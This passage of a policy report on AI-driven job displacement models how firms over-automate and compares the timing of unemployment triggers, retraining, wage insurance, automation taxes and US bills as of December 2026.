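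The MIT success rates follow the same kind of S-curve. At their pace, a task would go from 10% to 90% success in 10.7 years (own calculation), which is between the two paths. But that is how fast AI ability improves, and firms may adopt AI more slowly or faster than that.

### Why firms may not slow down

Firms can add to a rush of displacement even when they foresee it, because most of the losses fall on other people. In Levy Yeyati's model, a firm that dismisses a worker at the peak makes the queue longer for everyone already in it. The table compares the losses from dismissing a worker at the peak of the slow path with the losses from doing so five years later, in years of average earnings discounted to the start of the transition.

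| Who loses | At the peak | Five years later | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dismissed worker | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Other people in the queue | 1.29 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Total | 2.51 | 1.22 | 1.29 |

A firm that bears none of these losses will dismiss the worker at the peak if it gains anything by not waiting. Generous severance pay would only partly change this, because even a firm that fully compensated its own worker would ignore the 0.83 years of earnings that waiting saves for people it never employed.

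Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a cost that falls on competitors instead. Displaced workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces spending on what firms sell. The firm that makes the layoff keeps the whole saving in wages but loses only a fraction of the sales. In their model, each of N identical firms automates a share α of its tasks, up to the point where

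k · α = s − ℓ/N

Here s is what the firm saves on each automated task, and k is how quickly tasks become harder to automate. The industry loses ℓ in spending for each displaced worker, but each of the N firms bears only 1/N of that loss. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop automating at k · α = s − ℓ.

The paper's illustrative example has seven firms and a task that costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so s is $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so ℓ is $35. The firm that automates the task loses only $5 of that. If k is $100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximize their combined profit. Compared with no automation, profit per job rises by $6.13 at 35% but by only $1.63 at 65% (own calculations). Every firm would earn more if all of them held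 back, but 65% is the most profitable choice for each firm whatever the others do, so foreseeing the outcome gives no firm a reason to automate less.

The equation also determines which policies change a firm's choice.

| Policy | Effect on excess automation in the model |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None |
| Tax on profits | None |
| Retraining or wage insurance | Shrinks it, and ends it if displaced workers recover all their income |
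| Giving workers a share of profits | Shrinks it |
| Voluntary agreement between firms | Breaks down, because each firm gains by cheating |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes it at the right rate |

A basic income goes to everyone whether or not they lose their jobs, so automating one more task costs the firm the same as before. A tax on profits takes the same share whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining changes the choice because it reduces the spending lost with each job. The correct tax on automation is ℓ · (1 − 1/N), or $30 per task in the example. If retraining helped displaced workers recover 65% of their income instead of 30%, the tax could fall to $15 (own calculations). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, so that the tax shrinks over time.

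The paper's claim that only an automation tax can fix the problem is too strong once policies outside this list are considered. A tax credit for each job a firm keeps would affect the decision to automate in the same way, because the firm would lose the credit if it automated the job.

A more serious objection is that owners in the basic model spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for such spending, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear. If owners in the example spent half of their profits this way, each firm would automate about 61% of its tasks instead of 65%, still well above the 35% that firms would choose together (own calculation). But across a whole economy, the money that firms save on wages goes to owners, AI suppliers or customers, who spend or invest at least part of it somewhere. The model also leaves out governments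 and central banks, which can support total spending when it falls.

The paper acknowledges other limits. Its model has one industry and one period, and a tax in only one country might drive automation abroad. The paper argues that a model with several industries would show a larger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. It also says that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale at which firms' profits would fall. The paper's argument is a good reason not to rely on firms' foresight, but it gives no estimate of how much excess automation there will be. An automation tax would also require counting automated tasks, which is hard when an employee drafts half a letter with AI and writes the rest.

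### Three positions on timing

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. People who propose policies for AI and jobs respond to this dilemma in three ways.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, wants to act before job losses appear. His *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would create an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by a tax on the AI industry, to support job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who supports the bill, says that policy on internet platforms came years after the damage and that AI policy shouldn't repeat the mistake. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to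 prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of disruption doesn't justify withholding help that workers could use today.

If Kelly's fund starts too early, it may train people for jobs that shrink next, and its tax may discourage uses of AI that would have created work. If it starts too late, there won't be enough instructors and courses when workers line up for training, because adding them takes time even with funding.

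Others would wait for better evidence and then help the people who need it. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that the effects will be uneven, and so calls for targeted policy that can adapt rather than sweeping intervention. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, propose a way to choose whom to help. They estimate that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million US workers in highly exposed jobs could cope with a job change fairly well, but that 6.1 million could not, because they have little saved, are older, have narrow skills or live where there are few other jobs. Most of these 6.1 million workers are in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% are women.

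Targeting help too early can pick the wrong people. A government that targeted the heaviest users of AI in 2023 would have chosen programmers, whose numbers were still rising three years later. But waiting for proof can delay help until many jobs are gone. If an occupation of 440,000 people shrank by 3% a year, it would lose about 17% of its jobs before the household survey reliably showed a fall (own calculation).

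Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposes legislating now for support that starts automatically. His Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would let people collect unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. It would also set minimum standards for benefits across the states and cover more kinds of workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors unemployment insurance because it already exists in all 50 states and responds to many kinds of shock, whereas a universal basic income would need a huge budget and a new delivery system.

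Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) takes the idea of triggers further by tying different measures to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. At about 10%, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives that slow displacement, provided they apply to every firm, since a company that slows down alone loses business to those that don't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach much the same conclusion in their model. But 10% is a high threshold for a measure meant to slow displacement, because a long queue of unemployed workers will already have formed by then.

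If a trigger is too low, the government pays for extra support in every mild downturn. If it is too high, or uses a statistic that AI hardly affects, help comes late or not at all. But with a trigger, people at least don't have to wait for Congress to agree during a crisis.

### Which measures need the most time

Much of the disagreement about timing goes away when each measure gets its own starting date. The table gives this report's rough estimates of the time between deciding on a measure and seeing its first useful results.

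| Measure | Time needed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Weeks to months | States have to reprogram old computer systems |
| Wage insurance | One to two years | A new program has to verify people's old and new pay |
| More training capacity | One to three years | Colleges have to hire instructors and design courses |
| Layoff reporting and better surveys | Two years or more | Analysts need earlier figures to compare new ones with |
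| Tax changes | Months for existing rates, years for a tax on automation | Officials have to define and measure automation |

Data collection should start first, because nobody can go back and collect figures for past years. It is also cheap, and useful whether or not AI displaces many people. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on how firms adopt AI, better tracking of people who change jobs, and separate studies of vulnerable workers. Anthropic also proposes requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their products.

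The estimate for unemployment insurance assumes that the state systems work. During the pandemic, many of them could not keep up with claims, took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Replacing those systems takes years, so that work has to start well before anyone needs the longer benefits. There is good evidence for the benefits themselves. Levy Yeyati cites research on the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when about 9.3% of the long-term unemployed left the labor force each month. Ten more weeks of benefits lowered that rate by half a percentage point and had little effect on how many found jobs.

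Training takes longer than the table shows, because after a college sets up a course, each person still needs about nine months to complete it and find work. The quality of training is also uncertain. In its review of the evidence, Anthropic found mixed results for traditional government retraining and significant income gains from shorter programs that involve particular employers. A government that expanded capacity quickly by funding whatever courses exist might get more of the less effective kind.

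Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job with lower pay. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* gives the example of a 56-year-old pushed by automation into a much lower-paid job, for whom retraining may come too late to restore the lost income. US research suggests that wage insurance gets enough people back to work to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. A small program in several states would show which result applies to workers displaced by AI, but only if it started before large numbers of people needed it.

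Taxes are the hardest policy to time. Anthropic reserves new taxes, including possible levies on AI use, for its most severe scenario and says it isn't ready to advocate any of them yet. It is an AI company that would pay some of those taxes, so it has an interest in postponing them, although it says it is willing to pay its fair share. If an automation tax takes years to design, a government that starts designing one only when unemployment passes its historical peak won't collect any revenue until years later. Officials could define and measure automation now and decide whether to tax it when there is more evidence.

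Anthropic would start one other measure immediately, investment accounts that give every American a stake in the economy. An account holding $1,000 that grows 5% a year is worth about $4,300 after 30 years but only about $1,280 after five (own calculation), so these accounts would do very little for someone who loses a job in 2030.

### A trigger in detail

Wyden's bill sets its trigger at an unemployment rate of 8.5%, which is specific enough to test with Levy Yeyati's model. The test assumes that the rate starts at 4.5%, that the trigger uses a three-month average of the national rate, that everyone in the retraining queue counts as unemployed, and that a constant share of the queue gives up each month. The table shows when the trigger would fire at the model's reference capacity, and compares it with an invented trigger that fires when the average has risen by half a percentage point (own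 calculations).

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 8.5% | After about 14 months | Probably never; it peaks near 8% |
| Longer benefits begin | After about 16 months | Probably never |
| Invented half-point trigger fires | After about 4 months | After about 10 months |

The two-month delay on the fast path comes from averaging the figures and waiting for their publication. If states then needed several months to change their systems, as many did in the pandemic, the delay would be much longer. Even without that extra delay, people who lost their jobs in the first ten months and hadn't found new ones would use up their 26 weeks of benefits before the extension began. Still, only about a fifth of the eventual displacement would have happened by then, so the extension would begin before most of the people affected lost their jobs.

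On the slow path, 31.5% of workers lose their jobs and the longer benefits probably never start. The difference between 8% and 8.5% is too small to rely on, since a slightly higher starting rate would change the outcome. But the example shows that a trigger based on the unemployment level can miss very large displacement if it happens slowly enough. That matters more for people whose skills or location keep them unemployed for longer than six months than for those who find work quickly.

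Sampling error is a minor problem at the national level. The household survey measures the unemployment rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point (own estimate from its sample size), so sampling error could set off the trigger only when the rate was already close to 8.5%. State figures are much less precise. Anthropic notes that the existing extended benefits program, which depends on state unemployment, often starts late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

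Ordinary recessions are a more likely source of false alarms. US unemployment passed 8.5% in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the 2020 pandemic, and AI caused none of these rises. False alarms do little harm when the trigger extends unemployment benefits, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need the money too. The same trigger would work badly for a tax on automation, because the tax would start during an ordinary recession and penalize firms for job losses that automation didn't cause. The invented half-point trigger would fire much earlier on both paths, but it would also fire in mild downturns, so it makes more sense for low-cost measures than for doubling the length of benefits.

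The choice of statistic for a policy trigger matters as much as the threshold. Third Way would start extra support automatically when layoffs spike. This would miss the clearest change in US data so far, a fall in the hiring of young people without a rise in layoffs. A trigger based on benefit claims might do no better. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen with the unemployment rate. Unemployment benefits also depend on past wages, so graduates who can't find a first job usually get nothing even after the trigger is met. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for people who enter the labor market and still have no job after a documented search, but only when unemployment reaches recession levels.

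### Retraining and targeted aid when AI improves broadly

In Levy Yeyati's model, retrained workers move into a sector that automation doesn't affect. This assumption is doubtful when AI is getting better at most text-based work at the same time. Suppose a claims handler loses her job, waits a year for a place on a course and then spends nine months training as a paralegal. If AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time when she loses her job, on the MIT trend it would succeed about 75% of the time by the end of her course (own calculation). Law firms might be redesigning the paralegal's job just as she applies for it, and she could then have to wait for retraining again. The model doesn't allow for this, so it may understate the cost of fast adoption.

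Some training for office work can still be useful. Demand may grow in some of these occupations, and a short course risks much less time and money than a two-year degree. But a government that wants its courses to stay useful for longer should spend more of the money on training for jobs that need physical presence or personal contact. Anthropic suggests higher payments for people who move into fields with too few workers, such as healthcare, education, child and elder care, infrastructure and public safety.

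Licensing rules can slow such moves. About 24% of US workers hold a license or certification. Anthropic proposes giving federal money to states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the route to qualifying, without loosening the rules on what licensed workers may do. This could let more people qualify for licensed work each year without building new classrooms.

Aid for a single industry makes sense when a shock is concentrated there, as when imports close a region's steel mills. AI is likely to affect many industries at once. Customer support agents work for banks, airlines, retailers and hospitals, so a fund for the call center industry would exclude many people who do the same work elsewhere. Aid that requires proof that AI took someone's job would also miss people, because employers often have several reasons for a layoff, and someone who was never hired has no employer to certify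 the cause.

Even if AI improves broadly, the harm could fall mainly on some people. A lawyer and a secretary may have equally exposed jobs, but the lawyer probably has more savings and more ways to use the same skills. Governments could therefore give basic support to everyone who loses a job, and use measures like those of Manning and colleagues to decide who gets additional help. They could then target help without having to predict which industry AI will disrupt next.

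### Laws and proposals as of December 2026

US states have so far acted mainly on disclosure. Three require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Employers already name AI voluntarily in many announcements. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure is 21% of all the cuts it counted in that period. In November, the employers citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

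These figures are hard to interpret. A company may blame AI for job cuts because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or it may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The total is less than 0.1% of a workforce of 170 million (own calculation), and a count of announced cuts leaves out jobs that employers never fill. Mandatory reporting would be more useful if it also covered hiring.

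The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill introduced in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would do this. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled for that reason. The reports would still depend on employers' own judgment of the cause. In July 2026 a bipartisan pair of senators was also pushing for better data on AI and the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The Labor Department plans an AI Workforce Research Hub, and GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests ways for it to collect data often enough to guide policy.

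Proposals that would spend more money are further from becoming law. Kelly published his bill in September 2026, and Wyden introduced his in October with three Democratic co-sponsors, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. Outside Congress, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* gives costs for a separate insurance program for workers displaced by AI. The federal government has already created investment accounts for newborns, which Anthropic would like to extend to adults, but it did not design them to address job losses.

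Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the chances of Wyden's and Kelly's proposals in committee. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, and most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. Reporting and data collection are the most likely to pass because senators of both parties already support them, and a new tax on the AI industry is the least likely. Longer unemployment benefits might pass only once a recession has begun, but the trigger is meant to be in law before then.
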